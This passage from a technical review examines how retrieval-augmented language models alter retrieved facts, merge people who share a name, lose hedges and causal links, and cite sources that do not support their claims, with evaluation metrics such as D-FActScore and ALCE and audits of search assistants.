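When asked for a biography of the British businessman Rory Tapner, Self-RAG wrote that he had been chief executive of the private bank Coutts since 2010. The retrieved passage gives September 2010 as the date of his appointment, but its next sentence reports that he stepped down in February 2015 and that Alison Rose replaced him. The search had found the correct facts about Tapner, but the generator changed them by implying that he still held the job. This error differs from inventing a detail that the passage lacks, such as a birthplace.

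### A date and a count

The passage gives both the start and the end of Tapner's time in the post, but the generator kept only the start and so presented a past job as current. The model may have used only the sentence about the appointment and not the one after it. It may also have drawn on a profile in its training data from the years when Tapner still held the post. The output that Asai and colleagues print doesn't show which happened.

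Self-RAG correctly graded the sentence "contradictory" but kept it, because a bad grade lowers a draft's score without always removing the draft.

In the biography of the Indian singer G. Venugopal, Self-RAG changed a count of films into a count of songs. According to the passage, he has sung in more than 300 films and has over 500 albums. Self-RAG credited him with over 300 songs in Malayalam, Tamil and Hindi films. That is literally true if he sang a different song in each film, but it probably understates his output, since a film can contain several of his songs. A checker that tests only whether the statement follows from the passage might accept the number, even though it would mislead a reader.

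The same sentence also adds other languages, while the passage mentions only Malayalam films. Self-RAG graded the whole sentence "partially supported", which doesn't identify the faulty part. Asai and colleagues attribute the grade to song titles that the passage does not mention, but the printed sentence names no songs. Splitting the sentence into atomic facts would at least separate the count from the languages.

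### How common altered facts are

Min and colleagues sorted their random sample of 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies by what had gone wrong.

| Type of error | Facts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in Wikipedia contradicts a word, number or name | 10 | 33.3% | Eric Hacker was a baseball league's Pitcher of the Year (Wikipedia has Pitcher of the Week) |
| One sentence contradicts the fact in a less direct way | 3 | 10.0% | The film *Zero* was a success (Wikipedia calls it a commercial failure) |
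| Only the whole page counts against the fact | 7 | 23.3% | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (neither page mentions the other) |
| Subjective text copied as fact | 5 | 16.7% | A journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 3.3% | Little information exists about Zamfir Arbore |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% | The awards for *Kick* |
| Annotation error | 3 | 10.0% | Arbore worked for *Românul* (the *Românul* page confirms it) |

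Only the first two rows, which cover 13 of the 30 facts (43%), are clearly alterations. Min and colleagues call the third group "page-level contradictions", but their examples are claims that the page would probably mention if they were true, so they are closer to invented additions. Copying a journalist's praise word for word without attribution loses the information that it is someone's opinion.

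Alterations made up 13 of the 30 PerplexityAI errors sampled, or 43%. That is enough to show that they were a substantial part of its errors, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 27% to 61%. The sample is also too small to establish that word-level contradictions (ten cases) were more common than page-level ones (seven). If the 43% figure is right, about 5% of all the facts PerplexityAI wrote were altered, or roughly two per biography.

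Some of the 13 errors may have come from the retrieved pages, because Min and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia and not against the pages PerplexityAI had retrieved. For instance, the system dated Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to November 2023 instead of November 2020, but it may have either misreported a correct page or copied an incorrect one.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares answers with the exact text the model received. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models of the time, which answered questions, summarized news and described businesses. Annotators marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. In one conflict, the source recommended 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and added that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that the best pictures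 come between weeks 20 and 32. In another, a news article reported that most of about 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu by road, but the model wrote that a team had airlifted them.

Baseless text was much more common than conflicts overall, but the proportions varied by task. The test data from *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) imply that conflicts made up about 7% of the marked text in answers to questions and 34% in news summaries. This is probably because a summary needs nothing beyond the article, while the passages supplied with a question may leave gaps for the model to fill. If so, conflicts will make up a larger share of the remaining errors as retrieval improves.

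Annotators also overlook small changes. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, rechecked the 2,675 responses in the corpus's test set and marked 3,540 further errors. Of these, 38.6% were generalizations the source did not support, 25.4% involved numbers or logic, and 17.5% presented an inference as a fact. In one case, 100 people had fallen ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another 8.1% seemed to come from the model's memory, as when it changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to the more familiar "John Doe". These percentages cover only errors the first annotators missed, and a language model chose which responses the researchers re-examined.

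Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, used the biographies of 300 women whose English Wikipedia articles were generally shorter than the French, Chinese or Azerbaijani versions. Three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters expanded the English text with facts from the other language. A program then split the results into claims and compared them with both source biographies. Between 0.3% and 2.1% of claims contradicted the sources, and 16% to 33% were not supported by them, depending on the model, the language and the form of the input.

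The form of the input affected how often contradictions appeared. On average, about 1.0% of claims contradicted the sources when the models read the foreign text directly, 1.2% when they read a translation, and 0.4% when they received the new facts as a list of short English claims.

All these rates may be too low. The same classifier labeled 11.4% of the claims in the non-English biographies as conflicting with the English ones. Under the study's rule, a generated claim counts as contradicted if it repeats either side of such a conflict, so a rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly small. Some altered facts may also have been counted as unsupported, since that group includes claims that only partly match a source.

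Song and colleagues read 18 of the biographies. One gave the singer Juliette Gréco's birthday as 6 February 1927 instead of 7 February. Another placed Franghiz Ali-Zadeh's studies at the Moscow Conservatory instead of the Azerbaijan State Conservatory. A third replaced a 2000 edition of Xie Bingying's collected works with three separate volumes from a different publisher, all dated August 1999. The researchers chose people whose biographies contained very many or very few supported claims, so these cases illustrate the kinds of error but not how often each occurs.

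### Wider scope and greater certainty

A model can also change the meaning of a statement without changing any name or number. It can omit words that limit a claim, such as "some" or "may", while keeping everything else. Researchers have studied this mostly in summaries and paraphrases, where the model has the complete source in its prompt, so failed retrieval cannot be the cause.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three ways of widening a conclusion:

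- dropping a quantity, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Self-RAG's sentence about Tapner makes a change much like the second one, by extending something past into the present.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 widened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models never exceeded 20%. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries of the same medical articles. Asking for accuracy didn't help. On medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o's rate was 45% with a simple prompt and 60% with one that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text contained the wider conclusions, not whether the evidence justified them,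 so some of these changes may be harmless.

Models also change how certain a statement is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an X-ray finding, but a model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. The table shows how often the rewritten sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original.

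| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 (H) | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 (fl) | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In the news versions, some imitated science journalism, opening with "Scientists have" and using verbs such as "discovered". Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical text. Claude 4.5 (H) had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A RAG system that summarizes its documents before writing from them could therefore lose a hedge at either step.

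The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged which sentence sounded more certain. People agree only weakly about this, although the model's judgments were closer to the average opinion than a typical person's were. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained wording that showed how certain the claim was, so this error would have fewer chances to occur in ordinary reports.

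The two studies differ on whether less random word choice helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word increased changes in certainty. Both results can be true because scope and certainty are different properties, but on this evidence no setting is clearly safer for both.

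Song and colleagues note that biographies rarely contain hedged statements. Omitting these hedges is therefore probably a smaller problem in biographies than getting dates wrong, except where a biography reports something disputed, such as an uncertain year of birth.

### Why a similarity check misses a changed word

A cheap way to check a sentence is to measure how similar it is to the passage. As some retrievers do, the checker turns the two texts into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. It then calculates their cosine similarity:

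$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

In the simplest version, each number is how many times a particular word appears. Suppose the source sentence is "Velling directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2003".

| Sentence to check | Supported? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Velling directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2013 | No | 0.89 |
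| Her time in charge of the herbarium ended in 2003 | Yes | 0.29 |

The false sentence scores three times as high because it shares eight of its nine words with the source, and the wrong year counts no more than any other word.

Modern checkers use numbers learned by a neural network. They recognize paraphrases much better but still have trouble with contradictions. Song and colleagues measured the similarity of 600 pairs of claims with two such networks. Pairs with the same meaning averaged 96 to 97 out of 100, and unrelated pairs 36 to 51. Contradictory pairs averaged 88, higher than the 84 to 85 for pairs that agreed but in which each claim added a detail. A threshold that rejects most contradictions would also reject many claims that agree. The researchers made the contradictions by changing one detail in a matching pair, so high similarity was partly built in, but writing "Pitcher of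 the Year" for "Pitcher of the Week" is the same kind of change.

On errors that models made in ordinary use, Yamada and Arase's detector found baseless text far more often than conflicts with the source. It hides each word of an answer in turn and looks for a word in the source that fits the gap. If even the best match is too weak, it marks the hidden word as an error. It found 76% of obvious baseless text and 83% of subtle baseless text, but only 16% of obvious conflicts and 18% of subtle ones. An invented detail usually has no close match in the source, while an altered fact can be matched to the original. The detector caught an answer that gave "twenty" employees where the source had "four to fifteen", but missed one that said a pharmacists' association had "urged" laws it actually opposed, because the surrounding words were so similar.

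Models trained to compare meaning do much better when given the two conflicting claims side by side. On Song and colleagues' 100 contradictory pairs, a classifier trained to determine whether one sentence follows from another detected 95, GPT-5.1 97, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 99.

Checking a real answer is harder because the checker must first find the source sentence that conflicts with each claim. Yu and colleagues' system splits an answer into claims and compares each one with sections of the source and then with the whole. With GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, as its judge, the system found 41% of the answers that contradicted their source. Of the answers it flagged for contradiction, 63% did contradict their source. It can also treat a hedged statement and a firm one as equivalent when they cover the same topic.

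## True facts joined into a false account

A checker could compare every claim correctly with its source and still accept a false biography. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on a swimmer and an American football coach of that name. The model gave Hanley the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the coach's death year, 1970. A reader would conclude that Hanley died at about 34, which is true of neither man. The biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in it.

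The prompt included each passage's page title, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the model could have told the men apart. If the user meant the swimmer, the search had also returned a passage about the wrong man. But no passage stated that the swimmer had died. The model created that claim by joining two accurate statements.

### Checking facts in groups

FActScore misses this error because it checks each atomic fact alone. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of someone called Dick Hanley, and the sentence doesn't show that the biography was about a swimmer. Min and colleagues' automatic estimator partly avoids the problem by searching only the page of the person requested. That works if the tester knows which person was requested, but a bare name like "Dick Hanley" doesn't identify him.

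Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore), checks facts in groups:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, as for FActScore.
2. Put two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person.
3. Match each group to the real person whose page fits it best.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page and no other.

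D-FActScore divides the atomic facts $A_y$ of a text $y$ into $N$ groups, $A_{y,1}$ to $A_{y,N}$. Let $C_i$ be the page of the person matched to group $i$, and let $\mathbb{1}$ stand for 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the share of supported facts, as in FActScore, but with $C_i$ in place of the whole knowledge source:

$$\text{D-FS}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{a\in A_{y,i}}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C_i]$$

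Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley contains seven facts from the page on the swimmer and three from the page on the coach of the same name, and presents them as the life of one man. All ten facts then form one group. The swimmer's page supports the most facts in that group, seven of the ten, so D-FActScore is 70%, while FActScore is 100%. If the text had introduced the coach as a different Dick Hanley, the facts would form two groups, and both scores would be 100%.

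D-FActScore's penalty depends on how many facts come from the wrong person, not on how much they mislead. If only the date of death belonged to the coach, the score would be 90%, though the reader would still believe the swimmer died young. D-FActScore also doesn't test whether the text describes the person the user meant. A correct biography of the coach would score 100% even if the user wanted the swimmer.

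### The experiment with shared names

To find out how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a collection of 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people and things that share a name. On average, each name belongs to 4.6 Wikipedia subjects. For each name, a retriever returned five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The passages covered an average of 2.2 people with that name. Five models then wrote biographies, with instructions to use only the passages and to cite them.

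Human annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models, with about 21 atomic facts in each biography. They first decided, from the text alone, how many people each biography seemed to describe, then compared its facts with the pages of the people who shared the name.

| | ChatGPT | Llama-13b-chat | Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, human | 98.3 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| D-FActScore, human | 92.1 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
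| D-FActScore, automatic | 96.3 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| People the text seems to describe | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| People the facts come from | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies almost always read as the life of one person, but they combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama's score fell by 16.4 points under D-FActScore, a drop equivalent to between three and four facts in a typical biography. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT usually wrote a separate short biography for each person in the passages and lost only 6.2 points.

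One of the merged biographies describes John Hemming as a historian and explorer of the Amazon, which is true of one man with that name. It then gives him another man's school and a third man's physics degree from Oxford. The text gives readers no reason for suspicion, since a historian could plausibly have studied physics. The biography has a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 71%.

Llama scored higher than Tulu, another open model with 13 billion parameters, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping different people apart. The change in ranking is less certain than the fall in the scores, because Tulu was already half a point ahead on FActScore when a model scored the same biographies. Two annotators who labelled the same ten Llama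 biographies agreed on only 74% of the facts.

The automatic version of D-FActScore uses GPT-3.5 to split the text and group the facts. For each group, it picks the person in the five retrieved passages whose page supports the most facts. ChatGPT then checks the facts against that page. This version ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, and its scores for individual biographies correlated with theirs at 0.75. It was also almost as good as the annotators at counting the people a text seemed to describe.

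But the automatic version scored every model too high, by 4.2 to 8.0 points. It also gave a smaller difference between FActScore and D-FActScore: 8.9 points instead of 16.4 for Llama, and 2.4 instead of 6.2 for ChatGPT. It can therefore show which models merge people more often, but it underestimates how much they do it.

### Size and examples

Chiang and Lee then used the automatic version on all 500 names. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 86.4, and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 86.0. The larger model mentioned more of the people in the passages but still didn't make clear which facts belonged to whom.

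These results came from prompts that included two worked examples with ambiguous names. When the examples used unambiguous names, the larger Llama led by 2.4 points. The ambiguous examples raised the scores of three models by 0.8 to 2.8 points and lowered those of the other two by 1.2 and 1.7.

The examples may have helped so little because each sample answer described only one person, even when the passages covered several. A model could learn from them to choose one person, but none of the answers covered two people and kept their facts separate.

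For *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built about 36,000 questions about people, places and other things that share a name, and gave models passages known to contain the answers. One question asks when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 named both men and gave each the right dates.

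When Lee and colleagues added two worked examples in which the answer named each person and gave that person's facts, four of the five models improved. GPT-4 gave complete answers to 58% of the questions, 20 percentage points more than without examples. Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, improved by 10 points to 43%. The smallest Llama 2 model got worse. So examples can help if they show how to keep each person's facts separate, at least for short answers.

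The researchers also gave the models one passage at a time. The models then scored 0.70 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 that requires both the answer and the full name it belongs to. None reached 0.5 when given passages about several namesakes together. The models could evidently read each passage but had trouble using several together. Some of the drop occurred because the models left people out, not because they merged them.

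### Why citation checks miss it

A citation check tests whether the cited passage supports a single sentence or claim. Suppose the biography contains the sentence "Hanley was born in 1936", citing the swimmer's page, followed by "He died in 1970", citing the coach's page. Both citations are correct, but the word "he" wrongly makes the second sentence about the swimmer. The check misses this error because it never compares the two passages.

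Chiang and Lee argue from how citation scores work that a biography can be well cited and still false, but their data don't clearly show this. The cited passages fully supported only 55% to 73% of the sentences, depending on the model, so no model's biographies were, on average, both well cited and false.

Self-RAG's grades probably have the same weakness, though Chiang and Lee didn't test them. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage and grades the sentence against that passage. If the best draft for the second sentence came from the coach's page, "Hanley died in 1970" could get a top grade for support. The passage could also get a top grade for relevance, because the request gives only the name.

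### Newer systems

There appears to be no published D-FActScore result for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Wang, Prasad and colleagues ran the nearest later test in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), using 1,000 AmbigDocs questions and three models from 2024. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave every correct answer for 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o mini for 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B for 41.2%.

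These figures don't measure how often the models merged people, because an answer passed if it contained all the expected answers and none that came only from misleading documents. The merged answer about Senator Grundy contains both terms of office, so it would pass. Many of the failures were probably omissions. A further test used 200 questions with two correct answers, one of which was always supported by a single document. As the number of documents supporting the other answer rose from one to three, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by up to 8%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model favouring the answer with more documents.

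*DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) includes models from the newer Qwen3 family, but it scores sets of short answers to ambiguous questions. A model can list two people correctly in such a test and still mix up facts about them when writing prose.

Search products have combined true facts about different people into false accounts. When the American humorist Dave Barry looked himself up on Google in 2025, an AI-written summary reported that he was dead. The summary also correctly mentioned his Pulitzer Prize, according to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*. After he complained, the summary replaced his career with details about another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester, Massachusetts, who had died. A shared surname may be enough to cause the error. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google, alleging that a summary falsely accused him of sexual offences. He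 has said that the claims came from articles about another man with the same surname, CKOM reported. These cases show that the error still occurs, but not how often.

A system can ask which person the user means, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask for clarification even when they recognize that a question is ambiguous. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that turns an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents, always checks for this ambiguity before collecting sources. It runs one web search and has a model decide whether several notable people share the name. If they do, the user picks one, or the program stops if no user is present.

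### False causes and false sequences

Facts about one person can also form a false account. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, but "because" makes the sentence false. D-FActScore doesn't measure this kind of error.

A false link is harder to notice when it is plausible. Suppose a system writes that Marta Velling described eleven species of moss after leaving the Tarn Herbarium in 2003. The retrieved passage gives the year she left and the number of species, but not when she described them. If an annotator splits the sentence into "Velling left the herbarium in 2003" and "Velling described eleven species of moss", the passage supports both facts. Neither fact includes the word "after", so the annotator doesn't check the order of events.

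Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how often this happens. They took answers by GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to real users' requests, and split them into facts with SAFE, a fact-checking method similar to FActScore. Annotators compared the 451 facts with the original answers. On average, splitting an answer produced 24.5 facts and lost 1.24 links of cause, condition or time. Separately, 12.7% of the facts were incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For instance, one answer stated that gold could lose 20% to 50% of its price if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the split version omitted the condition.

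These figures count links that went unchecked, but don't show how many were false. Liu and colleagues also expect biographies to cause less trouble than other long answers because their structure is simple. A biography made up mostly of dated events has fewer links for a checker to miss, and if the text gives a year for each event, the checker can catch events in the wrong order by checking the years.

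To recover the missing links, VeriFact has three models compare the list of facts with the original text. When they find a missing link, a model writes it as a new fact, such as "Velling described the species after she left the herbarium", and the program checks it against web search results, as it does the other facts. This reduced missing links by 37%.

Other recent methods also make relations explicit. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model list relations such as cause, time and comparison before it splits a claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses a judge model to label relations between parts of a sentence. The label is "not enough evidence" if the evidence mentions both parts but doesn't confirm how they are related. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares the causal relations in a claim with those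 in the evidence. It can therefore reject a claim that one event causes another if the evidence shows that the first event prevents the second.

The order in which a text presents events can imply a cause without any linking word. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a woman who leaves her violent partner and later goes out with another man. If a text puts the outing before the violence, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event in the text happened.

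The researchers made 1,303 sets of such texts from summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, a program changed their order, and the model wrote a new story in which each event followed the one before. People read 200 of the new texts and found that the new order had changed the meaning of at least 96% of them at each of four difficulty levels. Several automatic judges then scored the true summaries and the rearranged ones against the original book or script.

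Each method's score is the percentage chance that it rates a true text above a rearranged one, so guessing scores 50. FActScore, with GPT-4o mini as its judge, scored 50.5. The best existing method, GPT-4o mini judging the whole text at once, scored 64.2 overall and 58.6 on the texts with the fewest changes in order.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a score that checks order as well as facts. DoveScore separates events from descriptions that have no place in a sequence, such as a person's nationality. It calculates the supported share of each, $S_E$ for events and $S_D$ for descriptions. A model then sorts the supported events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the text. The order score $S_O$ is the share of pairs that come in the same order both times. With $\alpha$ for the share of all facts that are events, the total is

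$$\text{DoveScore}=\alpha\,S_E\,S_O+(1-\alpha)\,S_D$$

If a biography has four events and two descriptions, all supported, but swaps two neighbouring events, one of the six pairs of events is out of order, so $S_O$ is 5/6. DoveScore is then $\frac{4}{6}\times\frac{5}{6}+\frac{2}{6}$, or about 89%, while FActScore is 100%.

DoveScore reached 65.3 on the test, almost 15 points higher than FActScore with the same judge model. It did only one point better than having that model read the whole text, and slightly worse than this on the texts with the fewest changes. Checking order is evidently difficult even for a method built to do it. The strongest judges tested were small or open models from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. The study had a model rearrange events on purpose, so it did not measure how often RAG systems do so by accident.

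### Documents that do not fit together

A system can also join facts from two documents about the right subject that differ in period or scope. Suppose a history of the Tarn Herbarium reports that its collection doubled between 1985 and 2000, and Velling's page gives her years as director as 1988 to 2003. A system might write that the collection doubled under Velling. Both documents are accurate, but she wasn't director for the first three of those years, when most of the growth may have happened.

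Unlike the biography of Dick Hanley, this sentence would probably fail a careful check, because neither document states that the growth happened while she was director. A judge shown both documents might still accept it, since the two periods mostly overlap. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims could hide the error, because the documents support both "The collection doubled" and "Velling was director", and only the claim that connects them is wrong.

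In Chen and colleagues' study of long answers, false joins across documents were much less common than added facts. But the annotators judged one sentence at a time, so they would not have counted a false account that emerged only when several supported sentences were read together.

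## Citations and self-checks that let errors through

RAG systems commonly use two safeguards against facts that are added, altered or wrongly combined. Citations let readers compare a sentence with its source, and self-checks have the model grade its own text before anyone reads it. Either can let an error through even when the prompt contains the right passage.

### Citation recall and precision

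*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which scores citations automatically. A system answers a question from 100-word passages and cites up to three of them per sentence. A judge model with 11 billion parameters checks whether the cited passages support the sentence. Let $\phi(C, s)$ be 1 if the passages $C$, read together, fully support the sentence $s$, and 0 if they don't.

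Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and for which $\phi(C, s) = 1$. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation is useful if its sentence passes the recall test and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation $c$ is irrelevant when

$$\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

In words, the passage doesn't support the sentence by itself, and the other citations support the sentence without it. The rule allows a second source that repeats the first, because writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

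In an invented example, a system has three passages. Passage 1 is the one about Marta Velling from the earlier examples. Passage 2 gives 1922 as the year the herbarium opened, and passage 3 explains how mosses reproduce.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Do they support it? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velling was born in 1951. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| From 1988 to 2003 she directed the Tarn Herbarium, which opened in 1922. | 1 and 2 | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
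| She described eleven species of moss. | 1 and 3 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| She won the Harrow Medal. | 1 | No | 0 of 1 |
| She left the herbarium in 2003. | None | No citation | – |

Three of the five sentences pass, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are useful, so citation precision is 67%. The last sentence lowers recall because it has no citation, even though passage 1 supports it.

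The judge model's decisions matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% of the time for precision. The model can't detect partial support, so it sometimes rejects a citation that people would accept as support for part of a sentence. According to the 2025 survey *Large Language Model Sourcing*, newer methods use general language models as judges and score single claims instead of whole sentences.

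### Self-RAG's citation scores

Asai and colleagues used ALCE's measures on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions that need an answer for each meaning.

| System, with retrieval | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 7B | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG, 13B | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| ChatGPT | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama 2-chat, 13B | 19.8 | 36.1 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Self-RAG did far better than Llama models without its training. Gao and colleagues found that the original Llama models could copy facts from passages but often cited the wrong passage or none. About three in ten of the larger Self-RAG model's sentences and citations still failed.

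Asai and colleagues emphasize that Self-RAG beat ChatGPT on citation precision, which they describe as whether the cited evidence fully supports a claim. ALCE calls that recall, and ChatGPT's recall was 5.3 points higher than the larger Self-RAG model's. Self-RAG's precision and recall are almost equal because it usually cites one passage per sentence. When every sentence has exactly one citation, the two scores must be equal because each citation passes or fails both measures together. ChatGPT's lower precision probably means that it often cited extra passages that added nothing.

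These "long answers" were short, as Asai and colleagues capped the other systems at 100 tokens and their answers averaged between 30 and 60. Citation recall also varies with the type of question. In Gao and colleagues' own tests, ChatGPT's recall was 73.6% on ASQA but 51.1% on questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum.

Sentences with citations may be no more likely to be right than sentences without them. In the biographies that Min and colleagues collected from PerplexityAI in 2023, 36.0% of supported sentences had citations, compared with 37.6% of unsupported ones.

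### Audits of search assistants and research agents

Later audits cover products that search the live web and write cited reports. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. About half were debate questions, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the rest. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. The table gives results for the six systems listed together in the paper.

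| System | Citations per statement | Citations whose source supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat, deep research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, deep research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
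| GPT-5, web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Almost three-quarters of YouChat's citations were correct, but its sources failed to support about three-quarters of its relevant statements. A reader who checked a few of its links would overestimate how well the whole report was supported.

The exact figures are doubtful. GPT-5's judgments had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments, and about 15% of the linked pages did not load, so some supported statements may have been counted as unsupported. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in its text and 50.3% in its table.

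A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence beside it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models as research agents. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, which a reader can notice at a glance. But the page supported the claim, which takes careful reading to check, in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

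When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, the two models on which they tested this. They attribute the drop to information overload. However, the test doesn't distinguish an invented claim from a true one attached to the wrong page, and a model with more pages to choose from has more chances to cite the wrong one. The test is also strict, because a citation at the end of a passage has to support every uncited sentence before it, and a claim fails if the judge is unsure.

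Other tests give higher figures, but the results vary too widely for a single percentage to describe how reliable these citations are. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

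*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in three open-source research systems, in which several models, or agents, pass notes to one another, by comparing each agent's output with its input. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support. The rest were citation mistakes: a missing citation, an incomplete set of citations, or a statement taken from notes that had no citation. A failed citation in AI-Q therefore usually did not mean that the orchestrator had invented the statement.

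Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sampled sentences. An AI-Q agent that summarized everything a search returned made mistakes in 62.0%. The systems used different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. The automatic method agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

### Citations the model did not use

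A citation can be correct even if the cited document had no influence on the sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Their example is a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the answer from memory and then looks for a document to cite. If it finds one that states the same fact, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and looks the same to a reader as a faithful one. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is also wrong.

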